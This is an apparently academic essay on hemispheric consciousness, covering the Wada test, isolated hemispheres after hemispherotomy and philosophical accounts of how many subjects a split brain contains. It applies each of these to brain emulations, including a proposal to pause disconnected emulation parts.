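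**Denial.** A patient may insist that he has raised an arm that is lying on the table. *Anosognosia and asomatognosia during intracarotid amobarbital inactivation* (Meador, Loring and colleagues, 2000) reports on 62 people tested while the hemisphere without speech was asleep. Of these, 88% didn't know they were paralysed, and 82% at some point failed to recognise their own hand, always taking it for somebody else's. What people believed about the paralysed arm also didn't always match where they pointed. In a group of 32, 23 thought both arms were in the air, yet 31% of the group pointed to the paralysed arm's real position on the table. These people were awake and talking, but one hemisphere had a poor grasp of what had happened to the other.

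### Memories that one half can't name

In 1978 Gail Risse and Michael Gazzaniga reported using the test to study memory. While the patient's left hemisphere was asleep, they placed an object in the left hand, so that the right hemisphere felt it. After the left hemisphere recovered, the patient couldn't say what the object had been but could pick it out from a set.

This is the classical split-brain result in somebody whose corpus callosum is intact. If both hemispheres had been awake when the patient held the object, the left would have received the information and could have stored its own memory of it, including the name. The experiment suggests that the left hemisphere doesn't recover this information when it wakes. The memory can still guide a choice, but the patient can't put it into words, even though the callosum is there to carry it across.

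There are more ordinary explanations. People recognise things more easily than they recall them, so the gap between naming and picking matters only if it is larger when the left hemisphere has been asleep. Loring, Lee and Meador, in *The Intracarotid Amobarbital Sodium Procedure*, tested this in 40 patients. Free recall was better after right injections than after left, while recognition was about the same, which fits Risse and Gazzaniga's result. But after left injections, patients also claimed to recognise more items they had never seen, so some of the apparent recognition could have been guessing. Drowsiness may have contributed too, since Meador and colleagues found in 1997 that patients' memory scores varied with their level of consciousness. A fair test would use many objects, compare the choices with chance, and include only patients who had been fully alert.

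If the result holds up, it makes a patient's later account of the test hard to interpret. Most of Wada and Rasmussen's patients believed afterwards that they had obeyed every command, and didn't know that they had been paralysed or unable to speak. A patient who says that nothing happened while his left hemisphere was asleep is reporting mainly what that hemisphere stored, and it couldn't store anything while it was asleep. His right hemisphere may have been conscious throughout.

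The experiment also weakens the argument that split-brain patients must be two subjects because they can pick out things they can't name. Risse and Gazzaniga's patients had a memory they could act on but not describe, and hardly anybody would say this made them two subjects for the rest of the day. So the pattern isn't enough by itself to show that there are two subjects. In split-brain patients, though, it extends to much of what they see and feel, and it lasts for years.

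### Blackmon's argument for many minds

In the paper that also discusses hemispherectomy, Blackmon uses the Wada test to argue that everybody has several minds, even with an intact brain. By a mind he means a conscious thing with enough cognitive abilities, and he leaves open whether it is also a person. He assumes that what a physical thing experiences depends only on its intrinsic physical properties, meaning those it has regardless of what surrounds it. Two things that were exact physical duplicates would therefore have the same experiences. The argument then goes:

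1. In some cases, there is something it is like to have one hemisphere put to sleep while the other stays awake.
2. To experience this, one must first have experienced interacting with that hemisphere, and then experience no longer interacting with it.
3. The experience of interacting with it depends on the intrinsic properties of a part of the brain that stays awake, namely the other hemisphere or some part of it.
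4. So the hemisphere that stays awake, or part of it, already had experiences before the injection.

The same reasoning applies when doctors inject the other side. An ordinary brain therefore has a left-hemisphere mind, a right-hemisphere mind and a whole-brain mind. Blackmon extends the argument to smaller losses, since people also survive small strokes and the death of single neurons. There should then be a mind belonging to the brain minus one neuron, another to the brain minus a different neuron, and so on, for billions of minds.

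The philosopher Peter Unger called a similar conclusion "incredible" and "absurd". Thomas Nagel worried that if a brain has more than one mind, the number becomes arbitrary. Blackmon answers that we just don't know how much brain is enough for a mind, and that we didn't know this before either. He also doesn't expect anyone to notice the extra minds, because whatever a connected hemisphere might be inclined to report would blend with the other hemisphere's activity before it came out as speech.

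### Does experience depend only on what is inside?

Even if the awake hemisphere has a mind during the test, and that mind depends only on the hemisphere's own properties, it doesn't follow that the hemisphere had that mind all along, because those properties change. Before the injection, the right hemisphere receives a constant stream of signals through the callosum, and during the test it receives far fewer. Blackmon's assumption is that if all of a hemisphere's intrinsic properties are the same before and during the test, its experiences are the same too. The assumption doesn't cover cases where those properties differ.

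Blackmon's longer version avoids this by starting from the experience of losing something. Its weak point is the third step. Somebody who loses a finger can experience the loss, but the subject who used to feel the finger was the whole person, not the person minus the finger. In the same way, a single subject might have depended on the whole brain before the injection and on a smaller part of it during the test. Blackmon anticipates this and stipulates that the experience he means belongs to something that was attached to the sleeping hemisphere and never included it. But then patients' reports no longer establish the first step, because a patient who says "I lost my words" might be a subject who depended on the whole brain before the injection. In a 2016 talk, *Independently Conscious Brain Regions*, Blackmon pointed out that hemispherectomy survivors can remember what it was like to live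 with the other hemisphere, but they could remember that on either account.

He considers three other objections to the same step:

- A connected hemisphere isn't a person, so it isn't conscious. Blackmon replies that a dog can be conscious without being a person. And if a hemisphere becomes a person only when it is cut off, then persons come and go during every Wada test.
- The mind is a non-physical thing that interacts with whatever brain is available. This rejects his starting assumption. He asks what such a mind would do if two healthy hemispheres were completely separated, since it might go with one, the other, both or neither.
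- The mind belongs to the brainstem, which both hemispheres share. Blackmon finds no empirical support for this, and notes that a brainstem could lose neurons too, so it wouldn't reduce the number of minds.

The Wada test offers some further evidence against the brainstem view. When researchers injected both carotid arteries, patients lost consciousness, although the drug should largely have missed the brainstem.

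Integrated information theory rejects the assumption itself. On that theory, a connected hemisphere wouldn't have a mind of its own, however well it would function alone, as long as the whole cortex has more Φ than it does. This avoids the billions of minds, but it implies that a change outside a hemisphere could make it conscious without changing anything that happens inside it.

### Pausing half an emulation

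Pausing one half of an emulation would be a cleaner version of the Wada test. Engineers could choose exactly which parts to pause, and no drug left in the blood from the first test would add to drowsiness in the second. They could also start both tests from the same saved state. To match the Wada patients, they would have to keep the brainstem, the back of the thalamus and the visual cortex running on both sides.

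Judging by Wada patients, and assuming that emulations can be conscious, the running half would probably still support a conscious subject, which might not notice that anything was missing. If the left half were paused, the emulation would probably be mute but able to follow instructions. The operator could repeat Risse and Gazzaniga's experiment by putting a simulated key in the emulation's left hand, restarting the left half and asking what the object was. If the emulation couldn't say, engineers could trace where the memory was stored and whether any of it crossed the callosum during questioning. The paused half would have no experiences of its own from the pause to reconcile, unlike a half that had kept running separately.

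An emulation could also supply the exact duplicate that Blackmon's argument lacks:

1. Run both halves for a simulated minute, and record every message that the left half receives from the right half, the body and the world.
2. Go back to the saved state and pause the right half.
3. Run the left half again with the same random numbers, and feed it the recorded messages at the same simulated moments.

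The left half would go through exactly the same states both times and say the same words. No surgeon or drug could do this to a brain, because nobody can replay all the signals that cross the callosum.

If experience depends only on intrinsic properties, the left half has the same experiences in both runs. If it is conscious when it runs alone, it was also conscious when the whole emulation was running, so the emulation contained at least one mind besides that of the whole. To avoid this conclusion, one would have to say either that the left half has no experiences in the second run, although it talks just as it did before, or that its experience depends on whether the messages it receives come from a running right half or from a recording.

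The problem is particularly awkward for computational functionalists. If running the left half's computation is enough for a conscious subject, it should be enough when the right half is running too. Functionalists can either accept the extra minds or add a rule that a computation doesn't produce its own subject while it is part of a larger conscious one. With this rule, pausing the right half would stop only the whole's mind. Without it, the pause would stop both the right half's mind and the whole's, while the left half carried on talking.

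## Is a hemisphere that has lost all its connections conscious?

Unlike the Wada test, which wears off within minutes, a hemispherotomy disconnects a hemisphere permanently. The tissue stays alive in the skull, and its neurons keep firing. If the disconnected hemisphere has experiences, the patient can't report them, because that hemisphere has no connection to the one that controls speech.

Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020), in *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, call such a case an island of awareness, meaning a stream of consciousness that gets no input from the senses and can't be expressed through movement. Nobody has confirmed that one exists.

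Cases of less complete isolation make the idea plausible. Dreamers are mostly cut off from their surroundings and still have experiences. Some patients given the anaesthetic ketamine lie unresponsive through surgery and later describe vivid, sometimes terrifying, experiences. In the severest form of Guillain–Barré syndrome, inflammation blocks the nerves to and from the body, and a patient can look brain-dead. Some who recover remember being vividly conscious while paralysed. But these people could report their experiences because they regained contact with the world. An island of awareness never regains contact, so any evidence for one has to be indirect.

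### Why hemispherotomy is the test case

Bayne and colleagues consider three places where islands might occur: brains kept going outside the body, cerebral organoids (small structures, grown from stem cells in a laboratory, that resemble developing brain tissue) and hemispheres isolated by hemispherotomy. Only the isolated hemispheres exist in living people. They also developed as part of a human brain, and researchers can compare each one with the patient's other hemisphere, which is clearly enough to support a conscious subject.

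After a callosotomy, each hemisphere keeps its own senses and muscles and its links to the thalamus and brainstem, so experimenters can question the right hemisphere through the left hand. A hemispherotomy removes all these connections, but the isolation may not be perfect. Fibres that carry smell sometimes survive, and a few routes through the hypothalamus and the crossing of the optic nerves may remain.

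Theories of consciousness disagree about whether a fully disconnected hemisphere would be conscious. Externalists hold that the physical basis of consciousness extends into the body and its surroundings, so they would probably say that fully disconnected brain tissue cannot be conscious. On the global workspace theory, the hemisphere would be conscious only if activity spread suddenly across its frontal and parietal areas, or their equivalents. On integrated information theory, the answer would depend on the tissue's Φ.

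### Three studies of isolated hemispheres

The first evidence came from fMRI. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues scanned two boys in Paris for *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (2020). Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues scanned a larger group in Bonn for *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (2026). Colombo and colleagues recorded electrical activity from both sides of the scalp, so their recordings from ten children also provide the best evidence about the isolated side.

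| | Blauwblomme and colleagues | Bauer and colleagues | Colombo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2, aged 17 and 4 when scanned | 26, but the isolated hemisphere analysed in only 8 | 10 children; 7 had a whole hemisphere disconnected and 3 the back part of one |
| Comparison group | 20 healthy children and teenagers | 24 healthy people | 44 healthy children, awake and asleep |
| Method | fMRI and blood flow, about 3 years after surgery | fMRI at rest | Scalp recordings while awake, before surgery and 7 to 35 months after |
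| Result in the isolated hemisphere | Networks still present, low blood flow | Default-mode network largely kept | Slow waves like those of deep sleep |

**Slow waves.** In the children's recordings, large waves slower than two cycles a second appeared over the isolated cortex, although the children were awake. For this side, as for the connected one, Colombo's team also calculated how steeply the signal falls off towards faster rhythms. This slope is the spectral exponent. Roughly,

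P(f) = c × f^β,

where *P* is the power at frequency *f*, *c* is a constant and *β* is the exponent. If *β* is −2, the power at 10 cycles a second is a hundredth of the power at 1 cycle a second. If *β* is −3, it is a thousandth. A more negative exponent therefore means that slow activity makes up more of the signal. The researchers use it because it depends on the balance between slow and fast rhythms, so a loss of tissue should distort it less than it distorts the size of the slow waves. It also separates conscious from unconscious states in people who can't respond, including those dreaming under ketamine.

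The exponent of the isolated cortex fell after surgery in all ten children. On the connected side, it fell in five and rose in the other five. The isolated cortex's exponent was between those of healthy children in the second and third stages of non-REM sleep, the third being the deepest. Nine of the ten values for the isolated cortex were outside the range for awake healthy children.

But this state differed from ordinary sleep. The waves were smaller and slower than in sleeping children, and there were no spindles, the short bursts of faster activity that the thalamus generates.

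The default-mode network is a set of brain regions that becomes more active when people remember, plan or daydream. Bauer's team correlated activity at one point in the network, near the back of the brain, with activity everywhere else. In healthy people, activity at that point rises and falls with the rest of the network and tends to move in the opposite direction from activity in regions outside it. In the isolated hemispheres, the positive correlations didn't differ significantly from those in healthy people, but the negative ones were weaker.

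Two of these patients were also scanned before surgery, when their default-mode network spanned both hemispheres. A month after surgery, it had become two separate networks. In one patient, the isolated half had lost its link to the front of the brain by five months after surgery.

The team studied only eight isolated hemispheres, so they could have missed moderate differences. They chose those eight because damage had spared most of the network, so the result is weak evidence about more heavily damaged hemispheres. According to Scientific American's *Can a severed brain remain conscious?*, the group's earlier preprint made the broader claim that the isolated hemisphere had all seven of the brain's core networks.

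Blauwblomme's team also tried to rate each hemisphere's level of consciousness, but only in the older boy, MA. They trained a program on scans of 45 brain-injured adults, of whom 26 were minimally conscious (able, for example, to follow a command or track a moving object) and 19 showed only reflexes. The program estimated a probability of 0.96 that MA's connected left hemisphere belonged with the minimally conscious group, and 0.65 for his isolated right hemisphere.

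The program had no category for full consciousness, so "minimally conscious" was the highest rating available, even for MA, who attended an ordinary high school and spoke three languages. The researchers describe his isolated hemisphere as closer to the adults who showed only reflexes, yet a probability of 0.65 favours the minimally conscious group, and Colombo's team summarise the result as minimally conscious. The only safe conclusion is that one boy's isolated hemisphere scored lower than his connected one, on a test designed for adults with very different injuries.

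### How all three results can be true

The two fMRI studies found organised networks, and the electrical recordings from the scalp suggest deep sleep. These results are compatible because the two methods measure different things.

Bauer's team analysed changes in blood oxygen with cycles of about 12 to 110 seconds, whereas Colombo's team measured rhythms of up to 20 cycles a second. Neurons could fall silent every second or so, as they do in slow waves, while activity in two connected regions still rose and fell together over half a minute. The two boys' surgeons also left the long fibres within the isolated hemisphere uncut, so its regions could still influence one another. The preserved networks may therefore mostly reflect the surviving wiring. The weaker negative correlations are even consistent with slow waves, since both also occur after strokes.

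None of the three teams made both kinds of recording in the same isolated hemisphere. And each marker has its own gaps.

- *Slow waves* usually go with unconsciousness, but not always. In a recent survey that Colombo's team cite, people woken from the deepest sleep reported no experience about 70% of the time, which leaves a good deal of room for dreams. People with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, are conscious despite large slow waves. Electrodes on the scalp could also miss a small patch of cortex that was more awake than the rest.
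- *The default-mode network* can persist without consciousness, like the other networks seen in hemispherectomy patients. Bauer's team call it a necessary condition, but even that is doubtful, because psychedelic drugs can disrupt the network while people have vivid experiences.
- *Correlations in fMRI* can come from blood vessels. In the younger boy, JJ, the isolated hemisphere seemed to be connected to the cerebellum on the same side. The connection disappeared when the researchers removed the signal from a large vein.

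Blood vessels can't explain everything, because the networks within the isolated hemispheres remained after the same correction. But the electrical recordings are the better guide to consciousness. People are least likely to report dreams when strong slow waves occur without spindles or increased fast activity, and the isolated cortex shows much the same pattern. Anil Seth, who worked on the recordings, told Scientific American that the most sensible interpretation is absent or diminished consciousness. This seems right, though the evidence shows only that the isolated hemispheres are probably unconscious.

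### Which of the lost connections matters?

The operation cuts several kinds of connection at once, including the link between the hemispheres. The connected hemisphere lost that link too, but its activity did not slow significantly, and callosotomy doesn't cause this slowing either. Colombo's team therefore think the slow waves come mainly from the loss of input from below the cortex, especially from the thalamus and the brainstem's arousal systems. So the slow waves don't show that a hemisphere needs the other one to stay awake.

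This explanation fits animal experiments, in which an isolated block of cortex about the size of a single fold settles into a slow rhythm of roughly one cycle a second. Marcello Massimini, another member of both teams, calls this the cortex's default state. In the children, though, the cut removes both arousal and sensory signals, so we can't tell from their cases whether a hemisphere that kept its arousal signals but lost its senses would be conscious.

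The results may also reflect disease, since all ten children had severe epilepsy from a malformation or from damage around birth. Even before surgery, the affected cortex had an exponent between those of wakefulness and light sleep. A healthy hemisphere might behave differently after the same operation.

Bayne and colleagues distinguish two roles the arousal signals might play. The signals might only *cause* the cortex to enter a state that produces consciousness, in which case electrical or chemical stimulation might wake an isolated hemisphere. Or activity below the cortex might be *part of* what consciousness consists of. Then stimulating an isolated hemisphere wouldn't make it conscious, however active it became, although a whole brain without a body could still be conscious. It's also possible that the brainstem is a cause and parts of the thalamus are a component.

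### A cut-off part of an emulation

Whether a cut-off part of an emulation would fall asleep depends on what happens to its arousal signals, which the builders could arrange in several ways. We therefore can't conclude from these patients that it would.

1. **The signals stop.** Suppose one machine simulates the brainstem and thalamus, another simulates the cortex of one hemisphere, and the link between them fails. If the model is accurate enough to reproduce what isolated cortex does, the second machine would probably produce slow waves.
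2. **The signals stay fixed.** The software might keep using the last value it received, or the builders might have made arousal a constant in every simulated neuron. The cortex could then stay in a waking pattern indefinitely. Whether it would be conscious depends on whether arousal is merely a cause or part of consciousness itself.
3. **The structures come too.** The operator might run a copy of the brainstem and thalamus alongside the isolated hemisphere. It would then have most of what a hemispherectomy patient has, except a body and a world.

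The third case is the most worrying. If an emulation can be conscious at all, it would be hard to explain why this part was not. The experiences of people paralysed by Guillain–Barré syndrome suggest that losing nearly all contact with the body doesn't end consciousness, at least for a while. The experience might also be unpleasant, since many of these patients have intense hallucinations. *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* makes a related argument, that a brain which developed normally might keep its potential for consciousness without any current sensory input. An emulation copied from an adult would inherit the results of that development.

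An operator could easily overlook the disconnected hemisphere, because the connected one would keep talking and the monitoring software would show only that a machine was busy.

Engineers could calculate a spectral exponent from the disconnected part's simulated signals, or use a version of the perturbational complexity index. To calculate this index in patients, researchers deliver a magnetic pulse to the cortex and measure how complex the brain's electrical response is. A complex response suggests consciousness. The pulse might trigger a seizure in a hemispherotomy patient, but engineers could test a saved copy of the emulation. However, the test might create an isolated conscious subject for as long as it ran.

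The result would be harder to interpret than to get. Cecconi, Laureys and Annen (2020), in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, object that a measure calibrated in one kind of system may mean something else in another, just as a temperature of 40°C is a fever in a person but normal in a bird. Scientists calibrate measures of consciousness against what people report, and an island can't report anything. Bayne's team replied that we face a similar problem with animals, and that isolated brain tissue at least has neurons like ours, unlike AI systems made of silicon. The second point wouldn't cover emulations.

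Computational functionalists would be less troubled by the difference in hardware. Engineers could also calibrate the measure on the intact emulation by comparing its scores with the emulation's reports when it was awake, dreaming and under simulated anaesthesia. This would show whether the measure tracked the reports, but not whether the reports reflected any experience.

### Pause it, and keep the saved state

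The safest policy is to pause any part of an emulation that has lost its inputs and outputs, and to save its state. If the part is conscious, this prevents an experience that might be frightening and that nobody would know about, and if it isn't, the only harm is a delay. The engineers could restart the part once they had restored the links.

The pause should be automatic, because a fast emulation could go through a lot before anyone noticed the fault. At 100 times normal speed, a 48-hour weekend would be 200 simulated days. The software could stop any part that had received no sensory messages and sent no motor messages for, say, one simulated second. It would have to count actual messages, since a part that keeps reusing the last values it received could look connected. Sleep would need an exception, so that dreaming didn't trigger the pause.

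Deleting the part is riskier than pausing it, because an isolated stream of consciousness might belong to a separate subject with its own interests. If the part has to keep running, for example while engineers trace a fault, putting it into simulated deep sleep is a reasonable fallback. But the slow waves of deep sleep are an imperfect sign of unconsciousness even in people, so pausing is better when possible.

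## How many subjects are there in a split brain?

If both hemispheres of a split-brain patient are conscious, it seems natural to count two subjects, but the patient acts like one nearly all the time. In *Brain bisection and the unity of consciousness*, Thomas Nagel (1971) listed five ways to describe such patients and rejected them all.

### Nagel's five options

1. *One mind, on the left.* The right hemisphere is an automaton. Nagel rejected this because losing the left hemisphere doesn't turn anyone into an automaton.
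2. *One mind on the left, with stray conscious events on the right that belong to no mind.* The right hemisphere's responses fit together too well to be stray events.
3. *Two minds, one of which can talk.* The patient's behaviour in daily life is too well integrated for this.
4. *One mind with odd, poorly integrated contents.* This mind would be attending to two tasks at once without connecting them, and it is hard to see what being it could be like.
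5. *One mind in daily life, which splits into two during experiments.* The experimenter does nothing to the patient's brain that could split a mind.

These objections vary in strength. Speaks (2006) summarises them for students in *Persons, brain bisection, and the unity of consciousness*. Nagel also worried that if two minds can pass for one in a patient, everybody might have two that normally run in parallel. He asked "Where is one to stop?" because surgeons could also separate abilities within a hemisphere, so each hemisphere might contain several minds.

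Nagel concluded that no whole number of minds fits these patients. He meant that the ordinary idea of a single person, which people apply without trouble to those with undivided brains, can't be applied to them, not that they have one and a half minds. Later philosophers have mostly taken up one of the options he rejected and tried to answer his objection to it.

### Two streams, always or only in the laboratory

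A stream of consciousness is a set of experiences that a subject has together. On the two-streams view, each hemisphere of a split-brain patient has its own stream, in everyday life as well as in the laboratory. The best argument for this view is that, since surgeons have cut the main link between the hemispheres, it gives the simplest explanation for the failures of access between the hemispheres.

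Getting from a failure of access to a split in experience takes an extra step. Bayne (2008), in *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome*, rejects the two-streams view but sets out the step clearly, using the trial in which "key" appears on the patient's left and "ring" on her right:

1. The patient experiences "key" and she experiences "ring".
2. If she had the two experiences together, she would have an experience of "key and ring".
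3. Nothing she says or does with either hand suggests that she has such an experience.
4. So she doesn't have the two experiences together.

The main objection to there being two separate streams of consciousness is that too much information crosses between the hemispheres. The patient N.G. couldn't match a pattern she felt with her right hand to one she saw on her left, but she could match a pattern she felt with her left hand to one she saw on her right. She could compare things across the midline without being able to name what was on her left, while another patient, L.B., could name things on his left but not compare them with things on his right. If the two streams were completely separate, the results should be more consistent.

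Defenders answer that each stream may have its own copy of the shared information, just as two people in a room both hear the same thunder. Bayne replies that philosophers usually tell experiences apart by their subject, content and time, so one subject can't have two identical experiences at once. He accepts that this problem disappears if there are two subjects, but he assumes there is only one. His objection therefore counts against two streams in one subject, but counts little against the view that the patient is two subjects. The rarity of conflict at home is a problem for both views, since two streams with the same sights and sounds could still have different moods and plans.

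Charles Marks and Michael Tye avoid this problem by holding that the patient has two streams only during experiments. Downey calls this the experimental aberration model. Nagel objected that the operation, not the experiment, changed the brain. Bayne adds that demanding tasks don't split the consciousness of ordinary people, so it would be odd if they split a patient's.

Peter Godfrey-Smith offers a partial answer in his review of Elizabeth Schechter's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. If a mind is a pattern of activity, a second one could appear suddenly when the pattern divides. An experiment changes brain activity by sending different information to each hemisphere. But the hemispheres are just as disconnected in everyday life, so the single pattern there would have to run partly through the body and the surroundings, as Susan Hurley proposed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia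 of Philosophy, Godfrey-Smith supports this with evidence from animals. Only placental mammals have extensive direct links between the hemispheres. Birds have far fewer and reptiles and fish fewer still, yet most animals act as single agents. This is good evidence that an animal can behave as a single agent without a corpus callosum, but weaker evidence about experience, because two streams of consciousness that perceive the same surroundings might also produce well-coordinated behaviour.

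### One stream that changes sides

Bayne prefers the switch model, on which the patient has one stream of consciousness that moves between the hemispheres. The model comes from the neuropsychologist Jerre Levy, whose experiments in the early 1970s used pictures made by joining the left half of one face to the right half of another. The patients gave a single answer on the vast majority of trials, and the hemisphere that didn't answer gave no sign, by word or expression, that it disagreed. Levy came to think that it should have objected if it had seen a different face.

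Other results point the same way. In 1973 Teng and Sperry asked six patients to count dots or numerals. The patients managed when these appeared on one side, but missed many when they appeared on both. In 1994 Pashler and colleagues concluded that the separated hemispheres can't choose movements independently at the same moment. The hemispheres also fall asleep and wake together, unlike a dolphin's. Bayne's explanation is that surgeons leave intact a system below the cortex that both hemispheres need in order to be conscious.

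He admits he can't fully explain why patients rarely notice any sudden change in what they experience. He points to people who ignore one side of space after brain damage. In a study in Milan, such patients imagined standing with their backs to the cathedral and left out the buildings on their left. When they imagined facing it from the far end of the square, they named those buildings and left out the ones they had just listed, and the inconsistency didn't trouble them. So damage can hide a change from the person it happens to, but a stream of consciousness that jumped between hemispheres many times a day would be much more disruptive than the gaps these patients missed in their descriptions.

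Lövgren's objection is more serious. In the key trial, the patient says "ring" and deliberately searches for a key, so both words guide speech or reasoned action. That is usually why we credit someone with an experience, yet the switch model denies that the patient experiences one of the words. Bayne could reply that "key" became conscious only when the left hand's turn came. Lövgren answers that two experiences can be disunified without happening at exactly the same instant, since the brain events behind a single unified experience are probably spread over time too. That works for a gap of a fraction of a second but is less convincing if the left hand starts searching several seconds later.

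The evidence that the hemispheres compete for attention is fairly good, although two earlier findings count against complete competition: patients could remember a separate sequence on each side, and they searched a display twice as fast when it was divided between the hemispheres. Even complete competition wouldn't settle how many subjects there are. The losing hemisphere may still have experiences, unless consciousness requires attention, which is unresolved.

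### Two experiences that share a third

Michael Lockwood proposed in 1989 that the patient's consciousness might be *partially* unified. Suppose there is a loud bang just as the two words appear, and the patient is frightened. Let A be her experience of "key", B her experience of "ring" and C the fright. Structures below the cortex that the surgeons didn't divide help to produce emotions, so the fright might accompany both words:

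A — C — B

Each line joins two experiences that she has together. Writing ~ for "experienced together with",

A ~ C and C ~ B, but not A ~ B.

A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and C and between C and B, it also holds between A and B. Being the same height is transitive, but friendship is not, since Ann and Bob can share a friend without being friends themselves. If being experienced together is transitive, every experience falls into exactly one stream and the streams can be counted. If it isn't, the sets {A, C} and {C, B} can overlap, and there may be no fact about whether they are two streams with a shared member or one stream with a gap in it. This gives Nagel's conclusion a precise meaning.

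Partial unity fits the data well, because patients show too much integration for two separate streams of consciousness and too little for one. It also allows the degree of unity to vary between the laboratory and home. Its critics mostly doubt that the idea is coherent.

The simplest objection to partial unity is that nobody can imagine it. Bayne agrees that this proves little, since nobody can imagine being a bat either. He objects instead that people can at least conceive that there is something it is like to be a bat, whereas anyone who attends to their own experience can see that if experiences A and B are each unified with C, they must be unified with each other. Even Lockwood, who proposed partial unity, had doubts about whether it was coherent. Hurley defended it against the objection about imagination, but Bayne points out that her defence gives up the usual definition of unity in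 terms of what experience is like.

Schechter, as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, thinks the complaint against partial unity would also count against two separate streams of consciousness. There is no single point of view from which to imagine either one, yet hardly anyone would dismiss two streams for that reason. This seems right. A person with an intact brain can learn by introspection how her own experiences fit together, but it's unclear why that should reveal how they must fit together in everyone.

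A harder problem for partial unity is telling one shared fright from two identical ones. The patient would look equally startled either way, and neither stream would contain any sign of whether its fright also belonged to the other. Schechter doubts that the fright is shared, since emotions also depend on the cortex. She argues further that if there are independent reasons to count two subjects, a shared fright would belong to both, which conflicts with the view that experiences are distinguished by whose they are. This argument isn't decisive, because two subjects whose brains overlapped might share an experience that depends on the overlapping part.

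### Can experiences stay unified when access doesn't?

One can also keep a single stream by denying that the failures of access show any split in experience. Bayne defended this view with David Chalmers in 2003, before adopting the switch model. They relied on George Sperling's experiments, in which people who were briefly shown an array of letters could name only a few but insisted that they had seen more. Perhaps a split-brain patient likewise experiences "key" and "ring" together, but a bottleneck stops her from using them together.

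Bayne later gave two reasons to doubt the comparison. First, Sperling's volunteers said they had seen letters they couldn't name, while split-brain patients don't report a fleeting glimpse of both words. Second, a bottleneck limits how much a person can report, but it doesn't explain why the patient can say "ring" but not "key" when both words are equally easy to say.

Lövgren has recently objected that if a split-brain patient's experience were unified, it would have to contain a feature she could never attend to, which Lövgren finds highly questionable. Someone deep in conversation may hear a drill for several minutes before she notices it, so an experience can exist while she isn't using it. But she could have noticed the drill at any time by listening for it, whereas the split-brain patient can't bring the two words together however hard she tries.

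His argument is an inference to the best explanation, so it doesn't prove that unity can't outlast access, but it shifts the burden of proof to those who think unity does outlast it. Bayne gave up the view for a similar reason. He thought that access is the best evidence anyone has about how experiences fit together, and that setting it aside leaves little to argue from.

### Two minds in one person, or one mind with conscious parts?

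Schechter holds that a split-brain patient is one person with two minds, which combines two of the answers that Nagel treated as rivals. In posts introducing her 2018 book, she bases the claim of two minds on evidence that the patient's experience, thought and control of action all divide between the hemispheres. Schechter (2017), in *Split brains*, says that most resistance to this claim comes from the fact that the patient seems to be one person. Her view accepts that the patient is one person while counting two subjects.

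Schechter raises the awkward question of why the hemispheres don't seem to recognise each other's existence. The left hemisphere talks as if it were the only subject, and the obvious explanation is that there is no other. Schechter thinks self-consciousness stays unified after the operation and uses this to argue that the patient is one person. But the hemispheres' apparent ignorance of each other is weak evidence either way, because a hemisphere that wakes from surgery with the same body, name and memories has little reason to suspect a second subject, whether or not there is one.

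Luke Roelofs accepts the conclusion that Nagel thought absurd. In a post for iCog, a cognitive science website at the University of Sheffield, he argues that both hemispheres are conscious, and that their consciousness and interaction make the whole brain conscious. On his view, an ordinary brain is a highly unified whole, a split brain in an experiment is a less unified one, and each hemisphere has smaller conscious parts. The view's strength is that it treats minds like other things made of parts. We don't have to choose between saying that a person has one brain and saying that they have eight lobes, because both are true.

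Most people feel that minds can't combine the way other things do, and William James gave the classic reason. If twelve men are each given one word of a twelve-word sentence, then however hard they think, nobody will be conscious of the whole sentence. Roelofs regards this intuition as a fact about human psychology that philosophers should try to get past. That may be right, but Roelofs still has to explain which relations turn twelve thinkers into one and which don't. The view is also hard to test, because it makes whether a split brain has one subject or two largely a matter of description.

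Pinto and de Haan's view that a split-brain patient is one agent with split perception is closer to the fourth option on Nagel's list. Its best support is the finding that patients can report a flash on either side, whether aloud or with either hand. Its main empirical weakness is that Miller saw no unified control in the German patients. The view also leaves open whether a single agent who sees "key" and "ring" but can't combine them experiences them together. If she does, Lövgren's objection applies. If she doesn't, her experience is disunified, and Pinto and de Haan need to explain why there is still only one subject.

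### What each position predicts

In a variant of the key trial, the patient answers with both hands. She learns which hand goes first only after the words disappear, then feels for an object among eight with each hand in turn.

| Position | What she experiences | What an experimenter should find |
|---|---|---|
| Two streams always | Both words, in separate streams | Each hand finds its own object, whichever goes first |
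| Two streams only in experiments | The same, but a single stream before and after | The split fades as the task becomes more like daily life |
| One stream that switches | One word at a time, or only one of them | One hand often fails, unless the stream switches in time |
| Partial unity | Both words, each together with shared feelings but not with the other | The same as two streams with copied feelings |
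| Unity without access | Both words together | The same as two streams |
| Two minds in one person | One word for each of two subjects | The same as two streams |
| Conscious parts in a whole | One word for each hemisphere, and both, loosely joined, for the whole | Nothing distinctive |
| One agent, split perception | Both words, for one agent who can't combine them | She can say that there were two words and show where they were with either hand |

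The switch model is the easiest to test. Suppose each hand finds the right object 90% of the time when only its own hemisphere has seen a word. When both hemispheres see a word, both hands should be right on 81% of trials (0.9 × 0.9) if the hemispheres work separately. If the patient registers only one word and the other hand guesses among eight objects, the figure is about 11% (0.9 × 1/8). A result near 81% would rule out this one-word version of the model, but not rapid switching or the possibility that the second hand relied on unconscious information.

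To test the claim that the split exists only in experiments, experimenters can also make the task gradually more like daily life, though they would have to keep out shared input at every stage. Evidence on the prediction about reporting two words is mixed so far. The remaining differences concern how to interpret the same behaviour, and no result from this trial could settle them.

### Counting subjects in a divided emulation

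What these positions imply for an emulation depends on what its halves still share. Suppose an operator permanently stops every message between them and gives each its own simulated brainstem, body and world. If each half is conscious, nearly all the positions imply two subjects, because the halves would have no common system to move a single stream back and forth, no shared fright to link their experiences and no way for one agent to control both. Someone who thinks unity can outlast access could still insist on one stream, but it would be as mysterious as a single stream shared by two strangers. Schechter might have to count two persons as well as two subjects, because the halves would soon have separate lives. Roelofs could still call the pair a whole with almost no unity.

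The positions come apart if the operator cuts only the simulated callosum and the halves keep one brainstem and one body. By analogy with the patients, these are the counts:

- **Two subjects:** the two-streams view, if each stream needs its own subject, and Schechter's view, which adds that they are one person.
- **One subject:** the switch model, unity without access, and Pinto and de Haan's view.
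- **One at some times and two at others:** Marks and Tye's view, if subjects go with streams.
- **No definite number:** partial unity, at least on Nagel's reading, and Roelofs's view, on which both counts are acceptable.
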